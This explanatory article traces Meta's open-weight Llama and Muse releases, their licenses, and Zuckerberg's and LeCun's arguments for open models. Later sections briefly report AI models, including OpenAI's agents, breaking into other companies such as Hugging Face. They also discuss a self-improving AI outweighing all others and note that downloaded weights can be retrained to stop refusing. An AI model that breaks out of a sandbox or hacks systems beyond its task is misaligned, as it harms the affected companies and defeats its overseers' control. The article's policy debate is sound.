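# Meta's leaders on open-weight AI models as a way to democratize research and science

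## Meta's open-weight releases and their terms, 2023 to 2026

Since February 2023 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has released the trained weights of many of its Llama and Muse models, which are large language models, AI systems that read and write text. Its main American rivals keep the weights of their best models private. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until he left to found his own company, have defended the practice as a way to spread research and power beyond a few rich firms. Critics answer that Meta's licenses restrict what people may do with the models, and that Meta keeps the computing power and data behind them. Much of the dispute is about which models Meta released, who could have them and what they had to agree to, all of which changed with almost every release.

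### What a downloader gets

A language model is a very large formula for predicting the next word of a text. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in that formula. During training, the developer compares the model's predictions with the words that actually come next and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, over trillions of words. The finished weights are saved as a file. Muse Glimmer, a model Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion weights, which would normally take up about 55 gigabytes of memory, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta reduced this to under 20 gigabytes by storing each weight in four bits, and at that size the model runs on a home computer with one graphics card.

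An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download, whatever its license terms and whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and outsiders send it text and get text back.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, so a hospital can try it on patient records without sending them anywhere. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for developers, the company "cannot access, view, or use your inputs or outputs" unless the user publishes them or passes them on. Researchers with the weights can also record the values passing through the network while it answers, change some of them and see what happens to the answer. Users of a closed model can mostly study only its answers.

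Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, at a small fraction of the original cost. Some closed developers sell this as a service but choose which models and methods to offer, while users who have the weights can choose for themselves. Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B through its download page and points people to a successor, Llama 3.3 70B. Because a saved file does not change, a laboratory that kept the older model can still repeat an old experiment on exactly the same version, which it could not do if a provider had switched off the only copy.

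The weights file does not contain the text the model was trained on or the training code. For this reason, the *Llama 4* entry in the OSAI Index, a catalog that rates AI models on openness, grades data, weights and license separately. The only information it has on the training data for Llama 4, Meta's 2025 model family, is a general description of a mix of sources. A person with the weights can therefore study what the model does, but can't check what it was trained on or retrain it from scratch.

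The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains the standard definition of open-source software and, since October 2024, a definition of open-source AI. Both require that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Meta has used the term "open source" more loosely, and the OSI rejects its use for Llama in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. Meta's own FAQ includes the question of whether Llama models are open source, but Meta does not answer yes or no. It writes that they come under a "bespoke commercial license".

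### Llama, 2023 to 2025

The table lists the language models in the Llama and Muse families whose weights Meta has released. B stands for billions of weights. The newest models, called mixtures of experts, use only some of their weights for any one word. These are the "active" weights, but all the weights still have to fit in memory.

| Release | Date | Size | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 7B to 65B | Approved researchers only, no commercial use |
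| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7B to 70B | Commercial use allowed; separate license above 700 million monthly users; no using outputs to improve other models |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8B and 70B | Much as Llama 2 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8B, 70B and 405B | Outputs may train other models, which must then have "Llama" at the front of their names |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 1B to 90B | As Llama 3.1, but no license to the multimodal models for people and firms based in the EU |
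| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70B | As Llama 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | 109B and 400B (17B active in each) | As Llama 3.2 |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30B | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816B (42B active) | Free for many developers; separate agreement for larger companies that host it |

Meta released the first LLaMA (it later dropped the extra capitals) for scientists. Academics, public bodies and industrial laboratories applied for access, and Meta decided case by case. The *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, which the Korean phone company SK Telecom wrote for its developers, lists the model as research only. Access stayed restricted for about a week, until somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan in early March 2023 and copies spread from there. Meta could ask websites to take the files down,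 but it could not delete copies people had already downloaded. Every later Llama license also relies on promises from downloaders that Meta has no technical means of enforcing, which some people see as a weakness and others as a virtue.

Five months later, Meta made Llama 2 available to nearly everybody. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets users run, change and redistribute the model for free, for business as well as research, once they provide contact details and click "I Accept". A company whose products had "greater than 700 million monthly active users in the preceding calendar month" must ask Meta for a license, which Meta may grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". The count is tied to the release date, so only June 2023 mattered for Llama 2, and a start-up that passed 700 million users a year later would have kept its rights. The clause therefore restricted a few companies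 that were already very large and did not affect universities.

The rule on outputs affected much smaller developers. Users could not use the model's answers "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 2 itself and its derivatives. That ruled out distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation is one of the cheaper ways for a small group to build a capable model, so the ban hurt academic laboratories more than the 700 million clause could. Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, told Fortune (2023) that he thought Meta wanted a little control over who used the model and for what. The license also has a use policy that bars military work and the operation of critical infrastructure, among many other uses. Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama 2 infringes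 their intellectual property loses the right to use it.

Llama 3 kept the ban on using its outputs to improve other language models. Meta dropped the ban in the *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024), dated July 23, 2024. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of the two texts, shows the change. Llama 3 had a naming rule for models built from Llama, and the new license extends it to models trained on "any outputs or results of the Llama Materials". In an example from Meta's FAQ, a developer uses the 405B model to generate synthetic training data, trains its own model on the data, and releases the result as "Llama Xxxx". The rule applies only to models that the developer distributes, so a model kept in-house can have any name. This was a real concession, and it came with the Llama model most worth learning from, which had 405 billion weights, almost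 six times as many as the largest earlier Llama. A university group could now publish a model distilled from it, provided the new model's name began with "Llama".

Two months later, Meta released Llama 3.2, which included its first openly released Llama models that took in images as well as text ("multimodal" models), but it did not license those models in the European Union. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants "worldwide" rights, but the exclusion is in the acceptable use policy, which the license makes binding by reference. Under the Llama 4 version of that policy, as copied in ScanCode LicenseDB, the rights to multimodal models "are not being granted to you" if you live in the EU or are a company "with a principal place of business in" it. The Decoder reported Meta's reason as "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act.

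According to Meta's FAQ, an American company may have its European engineers work on the models and sell the resulting product in Europe, and Europeans may use that product. But those engineers may not use the same models for personal projects, and a scientist who lives in France and works for a French laboratory has no license to use them.

The restriction on Europeans' use of multimodal models affected each release differently. Llama 3.2 still included two small text-only models that Europeans could use, and Llama 3.3 was text-only, so the clause did not affect it. The clause covered all of the Llama 4 release because both models that Meta released on April 5, 2025 were multimodal from the start, as Hugging Face (2025) noted in its welcome post. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* also kept the 700 million threshold but measured it as of the new release date. *The Llama 4 Herd*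 (2026), a technical survey of the family, lists Scout and Maverick as open-weight releases, while Behemoth, the "teacher" model at the top of the range, was only previewed.

### Muse: closed, then partly open

For more than a year after Llama 4, Meta released no open-weight language model. Its next language model, Muse Spark, was closed. It came out in April 2026 from a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The newsletter piece *Life After Llama* described the release as a pivot away from the open-weights strategy. In May, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Muse Spark was not suitable for open release. Meta released two improved versions, also closed: Muse Spark 1.1 in July (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*) and Muse Spark 1.2 in August.

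Meta returned to open weights on August 10 with Muse Glimmer, released alongside an essay in which Zuckerberg argued for open models. Glimmer is a small model for "agentic" work, meaning tasks in which the model uses tools and takes many steps by itself. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) noted that it was much smaller than rivals' leading models. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* page gives the base model's license as Apache 2.0, as does the copy of Meta's model card that the Hugging Face user arpecious reproduces in *Optime 30B*. Apache 2.0, which the OSI approved long ago, doesn't limit the number of users, ban military use, exclude Europeans or require users to display Meta's name. No Llama model had such permissive terms, though Glimmer has less than a tenth as many weights as the largest Llama.

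Meta released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion weights, on October 15 and offered the files on Hugging Face and three large cloud platforms (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). This was the August version, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates. Meta had also given it extra safety training, because a downloaded model runs without the filters that surround Meta's own service. It was therefore not quite the same model as in May, though the release looks like a reversal of what Wang had said then. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, recalled that Wang had announced the plan to open version 1.2 when Glimmer came out. Lambert estimated that the safety training probably lowered the model's score by about one point on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines results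 from many tests.

Muse Spark Open is a strong model, though not the strongest that anyone can download. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reviewed Meta's own test results. The model scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of agent work, compared with 31.1 for Inkling, an American open-weight rival. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored 76.4, behind the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 at 85.

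Meta returned to a license of its own, the new Muse Model License, for the larger model. In its announcement, Meta describes the license only as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Published accounts disagree about when a company needs a separate agreement. Riley reports that a company needs one if it sells the model as a hosted service and has taken more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month, across the company's entire business. Lambert's threshold is twelve times as high and would cover mainly large hosting firms, while Riley's would also cover many medium-sized ones. The difference hardly matters to most researchers, since Lambert also reports that the license permits internal research, and Riley reports that developers who adapt the model or build it into their own software pay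 nothing.

The remaining terms resemble Llama's. Products must carry a "Built with" label, and Riley lists military and critical infrastructure uses as prohibited. The rule on outputs is again the most likely to trouble a laboratory. Lambert reads the terms as covering whatever the model writes, which leaves it unclear whether anyone can safely train another model on its text. Llama 3.1 had settled that question two years earlier. Lambert expects many users to ignore the license and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. He may well be right, but a university's lawyers still have to consider that Meta might enforce the terms more broadly.

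The release did not include Meta's best model, Muse Wonder, which the company had introduced a few days earlier. Lambert ranks it on standard tests behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta intends to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. On November 9, Meta launched Muse Ember on its own paid service, at 10 cents per million tokens (word fragments) of input and 50 cents per million of output. In *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), the company presents it as a cheap model for agents' routine work.

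## Zuckerberg's case for open models

Zuckerberg made his fullest argument for releasing weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published on July 23, 2024, the day Llama 3.1 came out. He has returned to the subject three times since. He uses "open source" in Meta's looser sense.

### The 2024 letter

Zuckerberg begins with operating systems. In the early days of high-performance computing, the big technology companies each developed a closed version of Unix, and few people imagined that such advanced software could be developed any other way. Developers first adopted Linux because it was cheap and anyone could read and modify its code. It later became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix, and it now underlies cloud computing and most phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way. Llama 2 had matched only an older generation of models, Llama 3 was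 competitive with the best, and he expected Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

The comparison with Linux omits how Linux improved. Thousands of programmers contributed changes to a shared codebase, so each version included its users' work. Meta trains each generation of Llama itself, and nobody merges the many fine-tuned copies into the next one in the same way. Outsiders do contribute software for running the model faster or more cheaply, but much of it works just as well with a rival's weights. In *Case-in-Point*, a reply to the letter on the OSI's forum, the poster doubted that open-source AI had a clear flag bearer like Linux yet. The poster likened Meta's use of the term to Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative of about 2004, which mostly let people view code but not freely change it. That is too harsh on Llama, which people could and did modify.

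Zuckerberg wrote much of the letter for software developers. He argues that a company with the weights can train a model further on its own data and then distill it to the size it needs. The company can also keep sensitive data on its own machines, and it doesn't depend on a vendor that might change the model, rewrite the terms or cut off access. He estimated that running the 405B model on one's own hardware costs roughly half as much as using a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. A university laboratory gains as much as a company does from adapting a model and keeping control of it. But it may not save money, because the saving depends on having hardware large enough to run the 405B model and enough work to keep that hardware busy.

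Zuckerberg is frank about what Meta gains from open models. Apple decides what Facebook and Instagram may do on iPhones, and he complains about its fees, its arbitrary rules and the features it has blocked. He doesn't want another company to have that kind of control over Meta's AI products, so Meta needs a good model of its own. It also needs other people to use that model, because they will then write tools for it and chipmakers will tune their hardware to it. If Meta were Llama's only user, he writes, Llama would do no better than the closed versions of Unix.

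Zuckerberg argues that Meta loses little by giving the weights away. He says AI is so competitive that releasing any one model doesn't give up a large advantage, and that Meta, unlike OpenAI, didn't rely on selling access to models, so releasing Llama for free didn't reduce its revenue. He adds that Meta had benefited from openness before, saving billions of dollars after it published its data-center designs and suppliers standardized on them. These were good reasons for Meta in 2024, but they would be much weaker for a company that sold access to its models or had pulled ahead of its rivals.

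Zuckerberg turns last to the benefits for everyone else. He argues that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies and help startups, universities and countries that can't afford to build a state-of-the-art model from scratch. He points out that much of today's science already runs on open-source software, and he expects the next generation of research to use open-source AI. He also argues that if American companies kept all their weights private, spies would probably steal them anyway, since a model fits on a thumb drive. In his view, a few big companies and America's adversaries would then have the best models, while universities and small businesses went without. The point about universities is plausible and matters most for science, but he spends only a few sentences on it.

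### Safety through unequal computing power

Zuckerberg distinguishes intentional from unintentional harm in answering the common worry that releasing weights gives dangerous tools to anyone who wants them. Unintentional harm includes a chatbot giving bad medical advice, and would include a future system pursuing some goal at humanity's expense without anyone wanting it to. He thinks most fears about AI concern unintentional harm, and that open models are safer in this respect because many more people can examine them, as with open-source software.

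That is only partly right. Nobody can find a fault by reading through 405 billion weights, the way a programmer can find a faulty line in source code. Outsiders have to find many faults by testing, which they can also do with a closed model, though having the weights also lets them look inside. When Meta fixes a fault, the copies on other people's machines keep it until their owners update them.

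To assess the risk of intentional harm, where somebody uses a model in order to cause harm, Zuckerberg first asked whether the models of 2024 helped a bad actor more than a web search would. He accepts that individuals may one day use AI to devise entirely new harms. By then, he argues, it will be safer if everybody has models of about the same generation, because governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to stop criminals. He cites Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems catch attackers who run smaller ones.

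This depends on getting more out of the same model by running it on more chips, which is largely possible. Someone with a thousand times the computing power can run a thousand times as many copies or let each one work on a problem for much longer. Zuckerberg repeats the argument in his August 10, 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, where he writes that "the defenders will also have more compute" and, in some cases, more advanced models.

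This argument is hard to reconcile with dispersing power, because it requires large institutions to stay much stronger than individuals. If everyone had equal computing power, the defenders would lose their advantage. Zuckerberg could reply that he objects to monopoly, not to inequality. In 2026 he drew a comparison with a free society, where the police and the army have more weapons than private citizens. This reply is fair for governments, but companies own most of the chips. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, noted that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power. Even with the best open weights, a university would still be one of the weaker parties, while Meta would be one of the strong ones that keep others in check.

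### From caution to a "balance of power"

A year after the letter, Zuckerberg sounded less sure. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short statement dated July 30, 2025, he promised to share the benefits of superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) as broadly as possible, but he expected new safety problems and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Safety, which he had cited in 2024 as a reason to release weights, was now a reason to hold some back. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a hint that Meta might scale back its releases. About eight months later, Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights.

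Zuckerberg wrote about the subject again in a Wall Street Journal article, *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, on July 28, 2026. He presented broad access to powerful systems as the answer to cyberattacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). For biological risks, he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on how to deploy advanced models. The August essay is a much longer version of the article, and the technology writer M.G. Siegler found that the two match word for word in many places.

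Zuckerberg's main argument is that nobody can build a single AI that is good for everyone, because people's values conflict and any one system would have to favor some values over others. He would rather have many AI systems, each working for its own user and keeping the others in check, as competing firms and institutions do. He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win in court even with a bad case. If everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better lawyers.

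Zuckerberg also says Meta plans to offer everyone a free version and auction extra computing power to those who want to pay, which makes the example less persuasive. If defenders can get more intelligence from the same model by running it on more chips, so can a rich litigant, whose lawyer would check more precedents and rehearse more arguments than the free one. The gap might well be smaller than it is now, since even the free lawyer would be very good, but it would not close.

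The example of a superintelligent lawyer for everyone doesn't need open weights either, because the lawyer could run on Meta's servers. Most of *The Future is for Everyone* promises something similar, a personal agent for each user that Meta will provide for free or as cheaply as it can. *小扎炮轰AI末日论* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, had already pointed out that in the Journal article Zuckerberg was asking who gets to use superintelligence and had not called for all of it to be open source.

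The distinction matters for Zuckerberg's thesis because people who rent an AI lawyer from Meta depend on the company to keep offering it, keep it affordable and not change how it behaves. People who hold the weights avoid much of that dependence. If billions of people rent, Meta gains power over them that they can't easily check. Zuckerberg does propose some protections. He promises a private mode in which even Meta couldn't see a user's information, though Meta could still switch the service off. He wants several leading laboratories with different values. He is also giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for releasing models, but that power is limited to safety, and he acknowledges that he still controls Meta.

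Zuckerberg writes less about the open weights. He calls open source a force against centralization and writes that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon", which doesn't commit the company to releasing all of them. His most concrete evidence is a recent security incident at Hugging Face, where he says the company relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities.

His position on distillation matters more to outside researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation of their models, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that do it, according to Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026). Zuckerberg objects that all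 AI models derive from human knowledge, and wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Small laboratories and Meta would both benefit. Meta was behind its rivals at the time, and in the same passage it asks for looser rules on training data. Meta hadn't always followed the principle itself, as its licenses for Llama 2 and Llama 3 show.

Zuckerberg also opposes restrictions on foreign open models. He argues that such restrictions would leave Americans with worse AI and centralize it further, and he would rather remove the hurdles that American developers face. Yet he supports the export controls that keep advanced chips from foreign laboratories. This combination is consistent with the 2024 safety argument, in which everyone has similar models and the defenders have more computing power.

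### What became of the 2024 premises

Llama did not become the most advanced family of models. In spring 2026, WaveSpeedAI, an AI company, listed Artificial Analysis index scores of 18 for Llama 4 Maverick and 57 for the leading models from Google and OpenAI. Those models were about a year newer, so the gap was presumably smaller when Llama 4 came out. Muse Spark, Llama's closed successor, scored 52, which was fourth place according to *Life After Llama*. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, wrote that Llama had "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley".

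In 2024 Zuckerberg presented Llama 3.1 405B as the first open model at the frontier, meaning level with the best in the world. Veiga (2026) reports in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that in October 2026 he called the closed model Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". By that later account, Meta reached the frontier only after it stopped releasing the weights of its best models. This doesn't show that openness had held Llama back, because Meta had also spent billions of dollars reorganizing its AI division.

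Meta now also sells access to its models. In July 2026 it opened a public preview of the Meta Model API, which lets developers use its models in their own software, and Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Weiss (2026) reported. Muse Wonder costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Meta offers Muse Wonder Full only to subscribers to Muse Code, another of its products, according to its *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*. Income from these sales is probably still small beside the company's $64.6 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026. But a firm that hosts Meta's open models more cheaply can now take customers from Meta, which was hardly a concern in 2024. That may be why the license for Muse Spark Open requires larger hosting companies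 to make a separate agreement.

The claim that releasing a model gives away little advantage has weakened too. In the August essay Zuckerberg writes that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model. A company that believes this has a good reason to keep its newest model to itself for a few months. Meta did much the same with Muse Spark Open, which was two months old when the weights came out. Zuckerberg presumably still wants to avoid depending on another company as Meta depended on Apple, but Meta could avoid that nearly as well with its own closed model as with an open one.

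### Doubts about the motive

Mike Masnick agrees with Zuckerberg about open models but doesn't trust him to deliver them. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), he holds Zuckerberg more responsible than anyone for turning an open web into closed social networks, and recalls that Facebook sued a company that tried to build on its service. He thinks Zuckerberg began worrying about concentrated power at about the time Meta began losing the AI race. Fortune (2026) likewise suggested that Meta had returned to open models to regain momentum, when it also wanted to reassure investors.

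The digital rights group Fight for the Future (2026) fears, more specifically, that Meta will copy Google's approach to the phone system Android. Google gave away the core of Android, which helped it take much of the market, but kept control of the app store and other services that most phone makers wanted. Matt Lane, the group's senior policy counsel, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but that it needed support from beyond corporate interests like Meta's.

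Zuckerberg had answered part of this in 2024. He never presented the releases as charity, and a company that acts in its own interest can be more dependable than one that acts from generosity. He and Masnick point to the same two projects, React (a toolkit for building web pages) and PyTorch (software for training AI models), which Meta developed and gave away. Zuckerberg sees them as part of a long record of doing well from openness, while Masnick sees them as examples of Meta being open when this helps its market position. They could both be right. But a company's interests change, as Meta's did between Llama 4 and Muse Spark and again before Muse Glimmer. Zuckerberg's sincerity should matter to a laboratory planning years of work around future Meta models, though it needn't matter to one that already has Glimmer under its standard open-source license.

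### Doubts about safety

Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, responded to the August essay by pointing out that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He asked how Meta or anyone else could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", and called on governments to pause advanced AI development.

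Yank-Jacobs is more worried about competition. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for "pacing" AI development, but Zuckerberg did not join them. Yank-Jacobs argues that if Meta gains ground by putting speed ahead of safeguards, more careful companies may have to do the same or fall behind. He also objects to the balance of power because it would give something like "a machine god" to everyone, including people with evil intentions.

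Most of this applies to closed models as well, because a model can hack a company even if nobody has downloaded it. Zuckerberg replies that having many AI systems with different aims would keep any one of them from taking over, and that the most dangerous course would be for labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He answers calls to slow development by saying that a delay of even a month could let foreign models race ahead. He proposes that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that it can secure critical systems before the public gets the finished ones. This could work quite well against hacking, because defenders can use the same models as attackers to find security holes and close them first.

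Zuckerberg concedes that an AI that improves itself could in theory learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. With only a fraction of the world's computing power, it might then outweigh everyone else combined. This damages his argument, because having more chips would no longer protect the defenders. He proposes that Meta and other large companies build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while still devoting most of it to what people want. Everyone's safety would then depend on how a handful of companies chose to divide up their chips, which is close to the situation he wants to avoid.

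Biology is harder still, especially for open weights. Someone who spreads a pathogen needs to succeed only once, and a government can't make and distribute a vaccine as fast as a software company can send out a patch. Zuckerberg seems to see the difference, since here he relies on controls on physical materials and faster approval of treatments. He also notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble. If harmful examples emerge, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". With a closed model, Meta could do that within hours by blocking the requests. It can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, and anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing. For this risk, Meta has to take the care he promised in 2025 before it releases a model.

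## LeCun's case from science, and what researchers did with the models

Yann LeCun came to open models from a career in research. In the late 1980s he developed convolutional neural networks, which computers still use to recognize images, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He joined Meta (then Facebook) in 2013 to set up its research laboratory, FAIR, and became chief AI scientist in 2018. Zuckerberg took care to explain what Meta gained from giving models away, but LeCun, according to TIME's profile of him, regards openness as "a moral necessity".

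### Sharing and the speed of research

In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) told the US Senate Intelligence Committee that AI would progress "faster, more reliably, and more securely" if developers shared their models. He pointed to the 1950s and 1960s, when academics and corporate laboratories wrote almost all software, and computer makers set up groups in which users exchanged code. He expected that sharing would let people work with models they could never have built, and that outsiders would test the models, find their weaknesses and fix them in public.

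At the hearing, LeCun called for the free exchange of "ideas, scientific publications, open source code, and trained models", as quoted in NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*. This treats a trained model like a paper, as something other scientists need to check a result and build on it. In a 2025 interview with the Big Technology Podcast, he said nobody has a monopoly on good ideas and that open source brings in talent from all over the world.

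In March 2024, LeCun claimed some evidence for this, saying that people had downloaded Llama 2 millions of times and that thousands had offered ideas for improving it (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). This partly answers the objection that users' work doesn't feed back into Llama as it does into Linux, since Meta can use an idea without merging anyone's weights. But it doesn't show how many of those ideas ended up in Llama 3.

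The testimony is more cautious than much of what he said later. He told the senators that not every model can or should be open. He also argued that by sharing its models the United States would improve them faster than its adversaries could obtain and build on them. That was always doubtful, because a laboratory in Beijing can download the models as quickly as an American one.

### Assistants and the press

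LeCun's second argument is that people will need many different AI assistants, just as democracies need many newspapers. He expects people to replace search engines with assistants, which will be with them all day in devices such as smart glasses and will shape much of what they read and hear. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that no assistant can be unbiased, because people disagree about what bias is, and that a company that tries to offend nobody will fail. Only a few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch, so he wants those models to be open for other groups to fine-tune for their own languages and values.

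As examples, he told Fridman that a founder of the Indian company Infosys was paying for a project to make Llama 2 speak all 22 of India's official languages, and that a former colleague wanted to give people in Senegal, where doctors are scarce, medical information in local languages. In January 2024, he told TIME that AI was like Wikipedia, which no company on the American West Coast could have written by itself. He thought people around the world would help train AI systems only if they were contributing to an open platform.

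Customers can fine-tune some closed models too, within the developer's limits. More importantly, many assistants fine-tuned from one model may not be very diverse. Fine-tuning easily changes a model's tone, language and stated opinions, but most of its knowledge still comes from the text its first developer chose. In the testimony, LeCun even welcomed the prospect of one open model becoming an industry standard in place of dozens of different ones. Similarly, if every newspaper rewrote the same agency's reports, the press would be freer than if there were only one newspaper, but not as free as he wants.

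Fridman wondered whether voters on the left and right would each pick their own model and grow further apart. LeCun replied that all models could share a minimum set of guardrails, and each community would add its own. Open weights make that shared minimum harder to maintain, because users can remove the guardrails.

### Danger and regulation

LeCun's third argument is that restricting open models would do more harm than the models themselves. In a post in late 2023, he criticized Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, three prominent researchers who had warned about AI. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reported his view that regulating open research could leave a few companies in control of the industry. According to a copy of the post in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture",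 or shaping the rules to benefit their own companies, and said Hinton and Bengio were among those giving them ammunition.

Meta also had a commercial interest, and the other companies could gain from regulation and still sincerely fear AI. The argument is strongest against a law that would make developers responsible for every use of a model. A closed company could monitor its users and block some of them, but a university that had published its weights could do neither. A law that covered only the largest models would affect far fewer open developers.

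LeCun's position had not softened by June 2026, when he gave a keynote at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He called the dangers "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the 15th century. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed that their countries needed open models to be more than consumers of AI.

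His evidence on the dangers is older. He told TIME about a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which in his summary found that the language models of the time made it no easier to plan a biological attack. He told Fridman that laboratory skill is much harder to acquire than instructions. That point still has some force, but a result on the models of early 2024 is weak evidence about those of late 2026. LeCun told TIME that future systems were "a different story". For those he relied on progress, arguing that if everyone has access, the good side will stay ahead, and it will be "my good AI against your bad AI". This is close to Zuckerberg's balance of power argument and has the same problem with biology.

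In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on their own. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test AI. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the break-in. But someone who downloads a model can run it without a sandbox, so his argument is a better defense of AI in general than of open weights.

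### Doubts about language models, and the break with Meta

LeCun is calm partly because he doesn't believe that large language models lead to human-level AI. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, a report of a talk in July 2026, he estimated all the text on the internet at about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes and said that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone. In 2024 he had said the child took in 50 times as much. A child learns by seeing that a dropped bottle falls, which he thinks a model can't properly learn from text. He wants to build "world models", which learn from video and predict what will happen in outline rather than pixel by pixel.

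At the United Nations, LeCun made an exception for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but he did not expect human-level AI within two or three years. Zuckerberg, by contrast, is planning for superintelligence. If LeCun is wrong about language models, his reassurance about releasing them loses much of its basis. His argument about the press would still hold and would probably be stronger, since people would rely on a more capable assistant for even more of what they know.

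The same disagreement led him to leave Meta. He said in the July talk that during 2025 the company put its effort into catching up with its rivals on language models, in the belief that scale alone would produce human-level AI. In November he told Zuckerberg that he was leaving. He said in an interview reproduced in celebsover50.pages.dev's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI* that he could do his research "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta". He also admitted that Meta's published test results for Llama 4 had been misleading, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

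His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is based in Paris. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia and Samsung. LeCun says AMI plans to build open-source technology, but this is so far a promise. AMI will have to repay its investors, and it lacks Meta's advertising income to fund what it gives away.

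He has also criticized Meta's record on openness. He told the United Nations that he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to back an international open model, but "that didn't quite fly". In July he said that the West no longer had a credible open platform because Meta had stepped back from Llama, and that a political decision could cut off the Chinese alternatives overnight. Meta has since released Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, so his complaint about the lack of a Western platform is now weaker.

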